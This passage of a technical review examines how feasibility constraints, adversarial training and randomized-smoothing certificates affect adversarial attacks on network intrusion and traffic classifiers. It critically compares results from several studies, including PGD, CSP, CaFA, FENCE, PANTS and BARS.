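Each candidate rule requires the protocol to be in one set or the service to be in another. There are 12 non-trivial combinations. "TCP or SSH" is one of them, and the algorithm deletes it because the record with UDP and DNS satisfies neither part. Two rules survive:

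- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together these reject SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP and accept the four combinations in the data.

The researchers used a looser version in their experiments to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In this version, each rule names only one value per feature. The paper's own example has six such candidate rules, including "TCP or DNS", but the four records break all six. The looser version therefore learns no rules from the example and would accept SSH over UDP.

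Each rule lists 11 values, one for each feature, and a record satisfies the rule if it matches at least one of them. The algorithm kept 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD. It first grouped the values in numeric columns into ranges, so a change within one range cannot break a rule. A separate limit kept each feature within the values already seen for that type of attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues later tested these loose rules on bank marketing data. When the researchers broke known relationships between columns, the learned rules rejected only 7.9% of the resulting records, though they accepted 99.1% of genuine ones.

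### Repairing finished attacks with DPLL

Sheatsley and colleagues repaired invalid adversarial examples with DPLL (Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland), a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of logical rules. DPLL tries a value, works out what the rules then require, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

Suppose an attack outputs SSH over UDP, which breaks the first of the two rules above. If the solver keeps UDP fixed, it must change the service to DNS or NTP. If it keeps SSH fixed, it must change the protocol to TCP. Either repair gives a valid record, but the solver doesn't use the detector's output, so the repair may undo the change that fooled the detector.

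The 2021 study let the solver alter at most 20% of the features, or two of the 11. It chose the features whose values satisfied the fewest rules and kept the rest fixed. If no combination of values for those features worked, the repair failed.

The researchers tested PGD and their own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), on NSL-KDD and a dataset of phishing websites. At each step, PGD can change every feature, while CSP changes only the most influential one. Both attacks switched categorical features fully from one category to another instead of giving them fractional values.

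Up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned rules. After ten steps, nearly 60% of PGD's examples broke them, compared with at most 10% of CSP's. The solver could repair almost all of CSP's examples but failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing examples.

In the main result, enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy on phishing data, not network traffic. The researchers nevertheless concluded that constrained domains in general are more robust.

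CSP's advantage follows partly from the form of the rules. An attack that changes one column leaves the other ten values alone, so it can break only rules that the record satisfied through that column. PGD can change all 11 columns and lose every match at once. The comparison suggests that attacks on tables should change few columns, but arithmetic rules might rank the attacks differently, because changing only one column often breaks such rules.

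### Why the two studies disagree

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | adapted JSMA, a few columns | PGD, potentially every column |
| When the rules apply | after each change | after the attack finishes |
| NSL-KDD features | 41 | 11 |
| Protocol and service | both can change | neither is included |
| Accuracy on unaltered NSL-KDD data | 77% | 70% |
| An example the solver can't repair | does not arise | counts as correctly classified |

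Much of the disagreement comes from when each study applied its rules. The 2020 attack applied them after each change, so it chose the next change from a valid record. The PGD attack applied the learned rules only at the end, when a solver repaired the records without checking whether they still evaded the detector. In the botnet tests by Simonetto and colleagues, no examples succeeded after repair, while a search guided by the rules always succeeded against the same detector.

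An attack that applies the rules at every step can still fail. Sheatsley and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the rules sometimes confined the search to small "archipelagos" of valid inputs. A search that changes one column at a time can't cross the gaps between them. The 2020 attack could cross some of these gaps because it changed protocol and service together.

Which features the researchers kept matters more than how many. In the 2020 test, attack success stayed high until the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and the 2022 version warns that reducing the number of features may not stop adversarial examples. But the 11 features in the 2021 study exclude the two that the earlier attack changed most often, the service and the count of access-control operations. Six of the 11 are rates calculated over several connections.

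The researchers reduced the features because the number of candidate rules grows quickly with each one added. Including protocol and service would have multiplied the candidates by 210. By the paper's own scaling estimate, the learning run would then have taken about ten and a half hours instead of three minutes, so omitting the two features wasn't strictly necessary. Even with both included, the study's loose rules might have missed the relationship between them.

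The scoring probably explains much of the restored accuracy. If the solver can't repair an example, the study counts the original record as correctly classified. Suppose PGD fools the detector on all 100 records and the solver repairs 60 of them, all of which still evade the detector. The study would report 40% accuracy, even though the detector missed every altered record.

The phishing results may be close to this example. Ben-Tov and colleagues summarise the 2021 PGD results as 60% of examples being valid after repair and 60% being both valid and misclassified. If these figures are right, every successfully repaired example at that setting still fooled the detector, and all of the measured protection came from failed repairs. However, the original paper says the detector correctly classified many examples repaired after shorter attacks, so repair sometimes also undid the evasion.

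On NSL-KDD, running PGD for longer raised the detector's measured accuracy because the solver could repair fewer of the resulting examples. A real attacker would keep the best valid record from an earlier step. It is reasonable to count an unrepaired example as a failed attack, since the attacker can't send it, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the detector recognises attacks.

The 2020 study is still open to the objection that its changes may destroy the attack. A denial-of-service attack on a web server can't move to a chat service and still hit the same target, though malware that contacts its owner's server might be able to. The success rate of over 95% doesn't separate these cases. The 2021 study avoids protocol and service changes by omitting those columns, but its limits on individual features don't establish that the attack still works either.

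The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that simple protocol rules offered those detectors almost no protection, but it doesn't show that the full set of limits on a real attacker would protect them as little. The 2021 result shows that PGD is poorly suited to constrained data, not that the detector is robust.

### Better attacks and better rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the 2021 claim more directly by running their attack, CaFA, on the same phishing data with the same kind of learned rules. CaFA adjusts its steps to each column's range, keeps categories valid, and tries to change few features. A solver then repairs the result. CaFA produced valid, misclassified records in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 study.

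Small changes to the attack had a large effect on its success rate. An attempt to reproduce the 2021 version of PGD succeeded on 32.4% of records, while another version with tuned settings succeeded on 67.1%. Both used the same data and type of constraints, so a single success rate for "PGD with constraints" is a poor measure of how much protection the constraints provide.

Better rules did make evasion harder, though. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the learned logical rules with "denial constraints", which forbid certain combinations of relationships between two records. They varied the number of rules and scored each set on both how many genuine records it accepted and how many deliberately broken ones it rejected. As that score rose from 13% to 80%, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%.

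Some of that fall may come from overly strict rules. The rule set used in the main bank experiments rejected 11.7% of genuine test records, so an attacker could presumably produce some of the records that such rules exclude.

Adding denial constraints also didn't always make the adversarial records more realistic. In a small test with 11 phishing websites, the researchers tried to change each site's address and code to match its adversarial record. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the sites, and adding the constraints worked no better than just changing few features. The constraints had missed subtle relationships between types of links.

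These experiments used no network traffic, so their percentages don't transfer to intrusion detectors. But the experiments do show that the 2020 and 2021 conclusions can both be partly right. Loose rules may barely hinder a well-designed attack, while more accurate rules can block many attempts that would otherwise succeed.

### What happens when a filter discards invalid examples

The 2025 study by Grini and colleagues appears to support the view that constraints protect detectors. They report that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples on NSL-KDD were invalid, and that filtering reduced "severity" by 52.49% to 99.84% across most attacks. They don't define severity, but it seems to mean the share of examples that fool the classifier.

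The filter keeps only TCP records. Its pseudocode has no branch for UDP or ICMP, so it discards a consistent UDP name lookup along with records that no network could produce. The paper labels the pseudocode as the TCP case but lists no equivalent for the other protocols. If the experiments used the filter as printed, the share of invalid examples includes some that it rejected only because they are not TCP.

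The text and pseudocode also treat fractions differently. Suppose FGSM lowers the TCP column from 1 to 0.9. According to the text, the filter rounds binary values, which would restore the 1. The pseudocode instead casts the value to an integer, which in most programming languages turns 0.9 into 0, and the filter then discards the record. If FGSM had tried to raise the value instead, clipping would have left it at 1 and the record could have passed.

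The filter is too lenient in other ways. It ignores the arithmetic between columns. The paper also states that exactly one TCP service column must equal 1, but the filter only checks that at least one does. The reported share of invalid examples could therefore be too high or too low.

More importantly, the filter discards invalid examples without looking for valid replacements. Suppose an attack on the running example sets the TCP column to 0.9 and extends the connection from 2 seconds to 5. The filter may reject the result, but it doesn't test whether restoring TCP to 1 and updating the rate would produce a valid record that still evades detection.

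The paper also tested whether examples made for one neural network fooled other classifiers. These are some of the severity figures, in per cent:

| Classifier and attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Support vector machine, BIM | 51.84 | 1.70 |
| Support vector machine, DeepFool | 26.36 | 1.70 |
| Random forest, Carlini–Wagner | 39.20 | 31.39 |
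| Nearest neighbours, JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |
| Convolutional network, PGD | 54.38 | 0.16 |

The two columns probably use different denominators, since the success rate rises for nearest neighbours. A filter that only discards examples can't create new successes, but it can raise the success rate if the second column counts only the examples that remain.

The repeated 1.70 is also suspicious. After filtering, PGD, BIM and DeepFool have identical severity on the decision tree (2.35), the random forest (4.27) and nearest neighbours (0.85) too. Three different attacks would be unlikely to produce the same figures if they had changed the surviving records much. The figures may mainly reflect how often each classifier misses ordinary TCP attacks.

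It is also unclear whether the headline falls of 52.49% to 99.84% are relative reductions or differences in percentage points. The paper uses percentage points in the transfer test, where it describes a fall from 53.80% to 1.70% as a reduction of 52.10%.

Grini and colleagues also contradict themselves in their conclusion. They first say that constraints reduce the space of adversarial examples and make models more robust, but then say that restricting examples to valid ranges "often amplifies their impact on model vulnerability", particularly in transfer attacks. Severity actually fell in 41 of the 42 transfer results, and the only increase was for nearest neighbours and JSMA.

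They also suggest that complex models are more robust because attacks on them produced fewer valid examples. Four of the attacks produced none against the convolutional network. Those attacks rarely produced records that passed the filter, but an attack designed to stay valid might still evade the same network.

The study is useful evidence that success rates from image attacks can be badly inflated on traffic data. It can't show how much feasibility constraints protect detectors, because it measures only the attacks that remain after the poor ones are discarded, without a search for good ones.

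### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would use malicious flows that are already caught by one detector that performs well on recent traffic. It would run the same attack with and without constraints, allowing the same number of detector queries and the same computing time. It should also include attacks designed for constrained data, such as the Constrained Adaptive Attack, so that a low success rate isn't just the result of a poor search.

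Studies so far mix the effects of protocol rules with those of limits on what the attacker can change. To separate them, researchers should add the constraints in stages, starting with valid encodings, then adding rules linking protocol and service, then arithmetic rules, and finally holding fixed everything the attacker can't change. If the attack success rate stayed at 95% until the last stage and then fell to 40%, the protection would come from the limits on the attacker, not from the protocol rules.

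At each stage, the results should separate valid examples that evade the detector, valid examples that it catches, and attempts that never produce a valid record. A valid evasion found partway through an attack should count as a success even if later steps undo it. With this scoring, a longer attack could never make the detector look more robust.

Zaro's comparison of attacks with and without arithmetic rules comes closest to this design. But both versions prevented changes to features outside the attacker's control, so the comparison can't measure the effect of those limits.

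In the final stage, researchers would have to send the altered flows to a working copy of the target and count an evasion only if the attack still succeeds. Sheatsley and colleagues consider building such flows by hand intractable, and suggest using the traffic generator behind UNSW-NB15 to turn adversarial records into packets.

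## Does training on unrealistic examples protect against realistic attacks?

A threat model can be used to measure how exposed a detector is or to produce examples for training it. One that fails as a measure of risk may still be useful for training. A record with 0.9 in its TCP column is no evidence that an attacker can evade the detector, but training on it might make the detector rely less on features that real attacks exploit.

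Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The threat model determines S, the set of permitted changes. For each record x, the attack searches for the change δ in S that raises the loss most, and the training step adjusts θ to lower that loss. This requires new examples throughout training, so the compute needed to generate each one matters.

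Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared the time needed to generate unrealistic and realistic examples. For each botnet record, PGD took 0.12 seconds, while FENCE, which keeps related traffic features consistent, took 0.95 seconds. The gap was far larger for Windows malware. PGD took 0.002 seconds, while an attack that alters program files and runs them to check that they still work took 45.3 seconds. Realistic attacks also require someone to write the rules or build a safe place to run the malware. If unrealistic examples protected just as well, defenders could avoid this extra time and work.

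### Text, botnet traffic and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened models with each kind of example and then attacked them with realistic methods.

| | Text | Botnet traffic | Windows malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DistilBERT, a small language model | neural network | random forest |
| Unrealistic attacks | DeepWordBug, which misspells words | PGD with an L2 budget of 12 | PGD, and MoEvA2 with and without constraints |
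| Realistic attacks | TextFooler and PWWS, which swap in synonyms | FENCE | AIMED, which alters program files |
| Training | one ordinary pass, then four on adversarial examples | new adversarial examples during ten passes | 1,500 malware files supply examples to add to the data |

They also checked whether the attacks were correctly labeled "realistic" and "unrealistic". A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. None of the botnet records generated by PGD met the constraints on network traffic, while all of FENCE's did.

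For text, misspellings gave partial protection. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug training | TextFooler training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | none | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | none | 81.0 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
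| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News | none | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |

The PWWS rows are the fairest comparison, because neither kind of training used that attack. DeepWordBug training achieved 36% to 56% of the gain from TextFooler training, and extending it from 5 passes to 20 didn't eliminate the difference. DeepWordBug training lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points on the tweets, and TextFooler training lowered it by 3.2 points on the film reviews, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect negligible.

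On botnet traffic, PGD training worked as well as FENCE training. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random benign one (50% is guesswork), and its accuracy on records that FENCE had altered:

| Botnet | Measure | Ordinary training | PGD training | FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | AUC, no attack | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
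| Neris | accuracy under FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot | AUC, no attack | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| Rbot | accuracy under FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut | AUC, no attack | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 |
| Virut | accuracy under FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Neris, with gains of 96% from PGD training and 95.3% from FENCE training.)

The Neris result is impressive, since accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 100% while AUC fell by 0.2 points. The other two results mean less. An AUC of 63.5 is poor, and the attacker in this study starts from records that the detector already catches, so a perfect score excludes the botnet traffic that the detector misses without any attack.

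FENCE is also the only attack in the botnet test, and it follows gradients, as PGD does. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack did badly on botnet data, so the 100% may partly reflect a failure of FENCE's search.

For malware, the unrealistic examples achieved nothing:

| Training examples | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.60 | 76.25 |
| PGD | 90.60 | 76.83 |
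| MoEvA2 without constraints | 90.71 | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 90.60 | 75.75 |
| AIMED | 91.20 | 95.24 |

Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training on constrained MoEvA2 examples, which all satisfied the written rules for malware features, helped no more than training on PGD examples, which all violated them. So valid feature values are not enough to make an example useful for training.

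### Do the two kinds of example move the same features?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference between the three cases by comparing how the attacks move an input. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also compare the attacks' "aggressiveness", which is how far an attack moves an input divided by the distance to the nearest genuine example that the model correctly places in the target class.

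| Test | Cosine similarity | Relative distance, unrealistic attack | Relative distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that training on unrealistic examples helps protect against realistic attacks if the unrealistic examples change the same features as realistic ones, in the same direction and by about the same amount.

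The botnet data support the point about features. PGD changed every feature an attacker can control, though most only slightly, while FENCE left most features unchanged. Both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent on port 443.

Attacks that look this different can still have a cosine similarity near 0.9. Suppose FENCE changes one feature by 1, while PGD changes the same feature by 1 and another 431 by 0.02 each. Their similarity is 1/√(1 + 431 × 0.02²), or about 0.92. Training on PGD's records would then make the detector rely less on the one feature that FENCE changes, and the 431 small, impossible changes would do little harm.

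This depends on the L2 budget, under which PGD changes each feature in proportion to its gradient. If the L-infinity version changed all 432 features equally, its cosine similarity to an attack that changes one feature would be 1/√432, or about 0.05. If direction matters as much as Dyrmishi and colleagues argue, their botnet result may not hold for training with an L-infinity ball, which many intrusion-detection studies use.

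The malware attacks had much less in common. PGD altered almost all of the 24,222 features, while MoEvA2 altered only those that count byte values. AIMED altered byte counts and features that record which system functions a program imports, changing 266 features in every example.

The difference in distance is harder to interpret because the paper's two standard deviations are probably swapped. It lists a mean relative distance of 42.26 for AIMED, with a standard deviation of 0, and a mean of 0.02 for MoEvA2, with a standard deviation of 629.34. A ratio of distances can't be negative, and 1,500 non-negative values with a mean of 0.02 can't have a standard deviation that large. If the two are swapped, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's mean, and a typical AIMED file may have moved far less than 42 times the reference distance.

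The explanation also doesn't account for why the protection was only partial for text but complete for the Neris botnet traffic. The text attacks match at least as well as the Neris ones in direction and much better in distance. FENCE moved the records about four times as far as PGD did (0.49 versus 0.12), though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the two attacks "similarly aggressive" because the distances differ by only 0.37.

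The text similarities may also be high because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured them in the language model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to push a sentence towards the other class. They calculated the botnet similarities from the traffic features themselves, so 0.89 and 0.88 measure different things.

For text, they add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out, so DeepWordBug's miss some weak spots. This is plausible, but they measure spread by adding up distances from the centre, so an attack that produces a larger number of successful examples can score higher even if those examples are no more spread out.

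The training method is another possible cause. The researchers generated fresh PGD examples throughout the botnet detector's training, but gave the malware detector one batch of examples made by attacking a separate neural network. The comparison across the three cases therefore can't separate the effect of the data type from the effects of the model and the training method.

### Adversarial training on the TabularBench botnet data

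Simonetto and colleagues provide a stronger test on traffic, because they trained with one attack and tested with a very different one. They trained five neural-network designs on PGD examples, then attacked them with CAA, which combines a constrained gradient attack with an evolutionary search. Simonetto reports nearly identical results in TabularBench. These are the percentages of botnet records that each model detected:

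| Model | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, PGD training | CAA, ordinary training | CAA, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 94.0 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

VIME provides the best evidence that training on unrealistic examples can work on network traffic. The training raised its detection rate under a constrained attack by 53 points, with no measurable drop in its detection of unaltered botnets. TabTransformer and STG had no room to improve because CAA had not fooled them even without this training.

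When Simonetto attacked the ordinary VIME model without enforcing the constraints, the model appeared to detect 95.1% of botnet records, because invalid examples count as failed attacks. The constrained attack reduced detection to 40.8%. Training on unconstrained PGD examples largely removed this weakness, even though a tester using only the unconstrained attack would have missed it.

These CAA results come from the standard search. The ordinary RLN model largely withstood that search but failed completely in a longer one, so VIME's 94.0% is weaker evidence than it looks.

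TabNet clearly failed after PGD training, detecting about one of the 407 botnet records in the test set. Its overall accuracy was still 99.3%, because 99.3% of the records are benign. Its AUC fell only from 99.6% to 97.8%, so it still ranked most botnet records above benign ones. A lower cut-off might therefore have restored much of its detection rate.

Adversarial training can also reduce false alarms. RLN's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, rose from 81.9% to 90.4%. On this test set that means about 42 false alarms instead of 88.

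A high detection rate under attack can be meaningless if the false-alarm rate isn't reported. Simonetto also trained models on a mix of real and synthetic records. VIME, trained adversarially with synthetic records from a generator called TVAE, caught 100% of botnet records under attack. Its precision was 0.7%, the same as the share of botnet records in the data, so it was flagging practically everything as botnet traffic.

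Results on the benchmark's loan data vary just as much between models. PGD training raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. It lowered STG's from 53.6% to 12.1%, and also cut STG's accuracy without an attack from 66.4% to 15.6%. Because PGD training can protect one architecture and severely harm another, a defender has to test each model after training.

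These experiments don't show whether PGD training helps against a change of protocol or service, because CAA could not switch categories on the botnet or loan data. Training on fractional protocol values might not protect a detector against a full switch from one protocol to another.

### Training on packets that an attacker could send

Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, use a gradient attack only as a guide. Their system, PANTS, passes the attack's output to a constraint solver, which looks for packets that the attacker could send and that come close to that output.

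The loop has eight steps:

1. Compute the features of the original packets.
2. Run PGD, or ZOO if the model has no gradient, to get a set of adversarial feature values.
3. Rank the features by how far the attack moved them, after scaling.
4. Add the highest-ranked feature not yet tried to a list of targets.
5. Ask the solver for packets that match every target on the list, follow network rules and stay within the attacker's limits.
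6. If there are none, drop the newest target. In either case, return to step 4 until the loop has tried a set number of features, by default about half of them.
7. Recompute the features of every packet sequence the solver found.
8. Run the classifier on them and keep the sequences that it gets wrong.

Suppose the running example has ten packets of 500 bytes, and the attacker can pad two of them up to 1,500 bytes and add at most 0.4 seconds of delay. PGD produces an example with a mean packet size of 660 bytes, a duration of 3 seconds and a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. No connection has all three, because ten packets averaging 660 bytes sent over 3 seconds give 2,200 bytes per second.

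The solver starts with the mean, which has moved furthest on the 0–1 scale, and meets that target by adding 800 bytes to each of the two packets. It then rejects the duration target because the attacker can reach only 2.4 seconds. The rate target is possible because 6,600 bytes over 2.2 seconds is exactly 3,000 bytes per second. The attacker can produce the resulting connection, which matches two of PGD's three targets. Step 8 checks whether it still fools the classifier.

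PANTS can drop any of PGD's targets, but it always enforces the limits on the attacker. It tests many partial versions of the attack, which makes it more flexible than methods that repair a finished adversarial record.

Jin and Apostolaki tested this on classifiers that detect VPN traffic, identify mobile apps and estimate the quality of video calls, none of which is an intrusion detector. They considered an attacker at one end of the connection, who can delay, pad and add packets, and one along its route, who can only delay them. Neither can add more than 20% to a flow's duration, a limit meant to keep the traffic usable. The limit is reasonable for a video call, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that an exploit would still work.

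Across all the tests, PANTS succeeded on a median of 35.31% of inputs, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba, which uses reinforcement learning, and 10.31% for BAP, which trains a network to perturb individual packets. Success varied widely between tests. With the attacker at one end of the connection, PANTS fooled an app classifier built on a simple neural network 81.12% of the time and one built on a transformer 99.80% of the time.

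They then added the PANTS examples to the training data, retrained the classifiers and repeated the process. They also kept examples that had failed to fool the classifier, because these lie close to its decision boundary. The table shows the average improvement in robustness, apparently as a relative fall in the attack's success rate:

| Attack in the test | PANTS training | Amoeba training |
|---|---|---|
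| PANTS | 57.65% | 20.89% |
| Amoeba | 49.98% | 36.89% |
| BAP | 50.52% | 7.50% |

The Amoeba and BAP rows matter most for judging PANTS training, because it used neither attack. It protected against Amoeba better than training with Amoeba did. Amoeba's examples, like those from PANTS, stay within the attacker's limits, so realism alone can't explain the gap. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba keeps exploiting one weakness instead of searching for new ones.

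The protection also extended to stronger attackers. One app classifier was 72% more robust against an attacker who could delay, pad and add twice as much as in training and could also split packets. Synthetic traffic that wasn't adversarial hardly helped, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gains.

Accuracy fell slightly after the training, although they say that robustness came without a loss of accuracy. The lowest score fell from 89.0% to 86.0% among the VPN classifiers and from 76.7% to 74.0% for app identification. The best scores fell by less than one percentage point.

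For the app classifiers, Jin and Apostolaki also compared two ways of training on ordinary PGD examples. Replacing the original records with PGD versions throughout training made the models more robust against both PANTS and Amoeba but reduced their accuracy on normal traffic. Adding PGD examples to the original records preserved accuracy but didn't make the models more robust.

The malware experiment fits this pattern, because the researchers also added PGD examples to the data and saw no benefit. PGD did help the botnet detectors, which trained on fresh examples made against the current version of the model. How defenders use unrealistic examples may therefore matter as much as how unrealistic they are. How they use realistic examples seems to matter less, since simply adding them to the data worked for both AIMED and PANTS.

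### A fair comparison

To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same detector under each threat model, with the same training method and computing time, and test it on attacks that none of the training used. The threat models should be a uniform norm ball, perturbation limits that vary by feature, a constrained feature-space attack and an attack on real packets. A detector with ordinary training should get the same computing time.

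Dyrmishi and colleagues' main comparison used equal numbers of examples rather than equal time. At their measured speed, making 1,500 AIMED examples takes about 19 hours, while the largest PGD set of 6,000 takes 12 seconds. The flat results between 1,500 and 6,000 suggest that more PGD examples wouldn't have helped, but that was for one batch added to a random forest's training data. A fast attack could be much more useful if training used fresh examples in every pass. A comparison based on equal time should also count the hours people spend writing rules and setting up targets.

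A fair comparison needs to control for perturbation size separately. PGD's perturbations on Neris were about a quarter the size of FENCE's, partly because the researchers stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the model. The smaller perturbations may explain why PGD training reduced AUC less. Future experiments could match average sizes, as Erdemir and colleagues did for non-uniform budgets, or train at several sizes and compare the best result for each threat model.

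The test attacks should include a long evolutionary search, packet changes against a working target, and simple tricks that need no optimisation, such as pauses and padding. At least one attack should switch protocol or service where it would still work afterwards, as when malware contacts its owner's server. Every detector should run at the same false-alarm rate, so that none can score well by flagging everything.

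If norm-ball training caught as many of these attacks as packet-level training, defenders could keep using norm-ball training, which takes fewer resources. If it failed only on category switches, they could add real switches to the training data and keep PGD for the numeric columns.

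## What robustness guarantees cover on network traffic

A detector may withstand an attack only because the attack's search was weak. A robustness certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a stated set alters the prediction. Zaro's exact search provides such proofs for tree ensembles. Exact proofs are slow for neural networks, so most certificates for traffic detectors come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the detector's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. These certificates hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

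### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing takes a record x and works in four steps:

1. Add random noise to every column, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify the noisy copy with the ordinary detector.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.
4. From the votes, compute p, a cautious lower estimate of how often a noisy copy gets the winning label.

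If p is above one half, the winning label is the same for every record within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. A small change to the record shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes can't change. R is the distance at which the majority's share of the votes could fall to one half in the worst case.

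Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies of the running example as malicious. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, R is 0.32. The certificate therefore covers padding the connection by 1,000 bytes, which moved the record by an L2 distance of about 0.07, but not stretching the connection from 2 to 60 seconds, which moved it by 0.58.

The number of copies limits the radius R. If all 200 copies of a record are classified as malicious, the tester can be 99.9% sure only that p is at least 0.966, which gives R = 0.456. With 10,000 unanimous copies, R rises to 0.80. The guarantee applies to the vote over the copies, not to the original detector, so an operator who wants it has to classify many copies of every flow.

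### One radius for every column

Equal noise gives every feature the same certified radius, which is limited by the most sensitive feature. For example, suppose a linear detector has a weight of 5 on bytes and 0.5 on duration, both scaled to 0–1, and a record's score is 0.5 from the threshold. Smoothing gives R = 0.5/√(5² + 0.5²), or about 0.10. Duration alone could move across its whole range without changing the label, but the certificate covers changes of only about 0.10 because a much larger change in bytes could flip the label.

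In one-hot columns, noise with σ = 0.25 could turn TCP from (1, 0, 0) into (0.87, 0.31, −0.12), which does not represent any protocol. The proof still holds, since it requires only that the detector return a label for any list of numbers. But switching from TCP to UDP is a change of 1.41 in L2 distance, so a radius of 0.32 covers only fractional changes to these columns, not a change of protocol.

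A larger radius is hard to certify. At σ = 0.25, certifying a distance of 1.41 would take about 900 million noisy copies, all classified the same way. At σ = 1, the same distance requires only p = 0.92, but the UDP column is then higher than the TCP column in 24% of the noisy copies of a TCP record. To reach that p, the detector would have to give the same answer almost regardless of protocol.

### BARS: separate noise for each feature

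*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shapes the noise separately for each feature. It first learns how much noise each feature can take by pushing noisy copies towards the detector's decision boundary from both sides, with an extra training term that keeps the noise from becoming too small in any feature. It then scales all the noise up or down together until the average radius stops growing. To certify a record, it uses 100 noisy copies to find the winning label and 10,000 to estimate p.

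In the simplest version, feature i gets noise with its own scale wᵢ, and its radius is

rᵢ = wᵢ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The result is a separate radius for each feature. In the linear example, setting the noise in inverse proportion to the weights gives a radius of 0.07 for bytes and 0.71 for duration, instead of 0.10 for both. If duration ranges up to 100 seconds and bytes up to 100,000, the largest certified pause grows from 10 seconds to 71, while the largest certified padding shrinks from 10,000 bytes to about 7,100.

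Each rᵢ is the farthest that feature i can move if no other feature moves. The certified set is an ellipsoid, as in the non-uniform budgets of Erdemir and colleagues, so the features can't all move by their full radii at once. If 80 features each move by the same fraction of their radius, that fraction can be at most 11%.

Wang and colleagues tested three detectors. Kitsune learns only from benign traffic and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. CADE looks for traffic from classes absent from its training data. ACID sorts traffic into known classes, here one benign and three malicious. The table gives the average radius over all features and records, with wrong predictions counted as zero:

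| Detector and traffic | Equal noise | BARS, linear | BARS, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign (Mirai data) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| Kitsune, benign (SSDP flood data) | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| CADE, denial of service | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

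BARS certified 1,000 Kitsune records in about 20 seconds, while one of the exact methods took three to four hours.

Of the three detectors' radii, only ACID's for malicious classes bear on an attacker who wants an attack to pass as benign. BARS skips any record that Kitsune flags as anomalous or that CADE assigns to an unseen class, on the grounds that such records lie far from the boundary. Kitsune's radii therefore measure how far benign traffic can move before it raises a false alarm, and CADE's measure how far known traffic can move before it is assigned to an unseen class.

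The general version, which changes the shape of the noise as well as its scale, has the largest radii in the table, but an operator can't reproduce the noise its theorem requires. The theorem compares the vote at the original record with a vote at the altered record under different noise. That second noise depends on what the attacker changed, which an operator who receives the altered record doesn't know. The linear version doesn't have this problem, so its figures are safer to rely on. But even in the linear version, the researchers fit separate noise for each traffic class, so an operator would have to choose the noise before the vote has identified the class.

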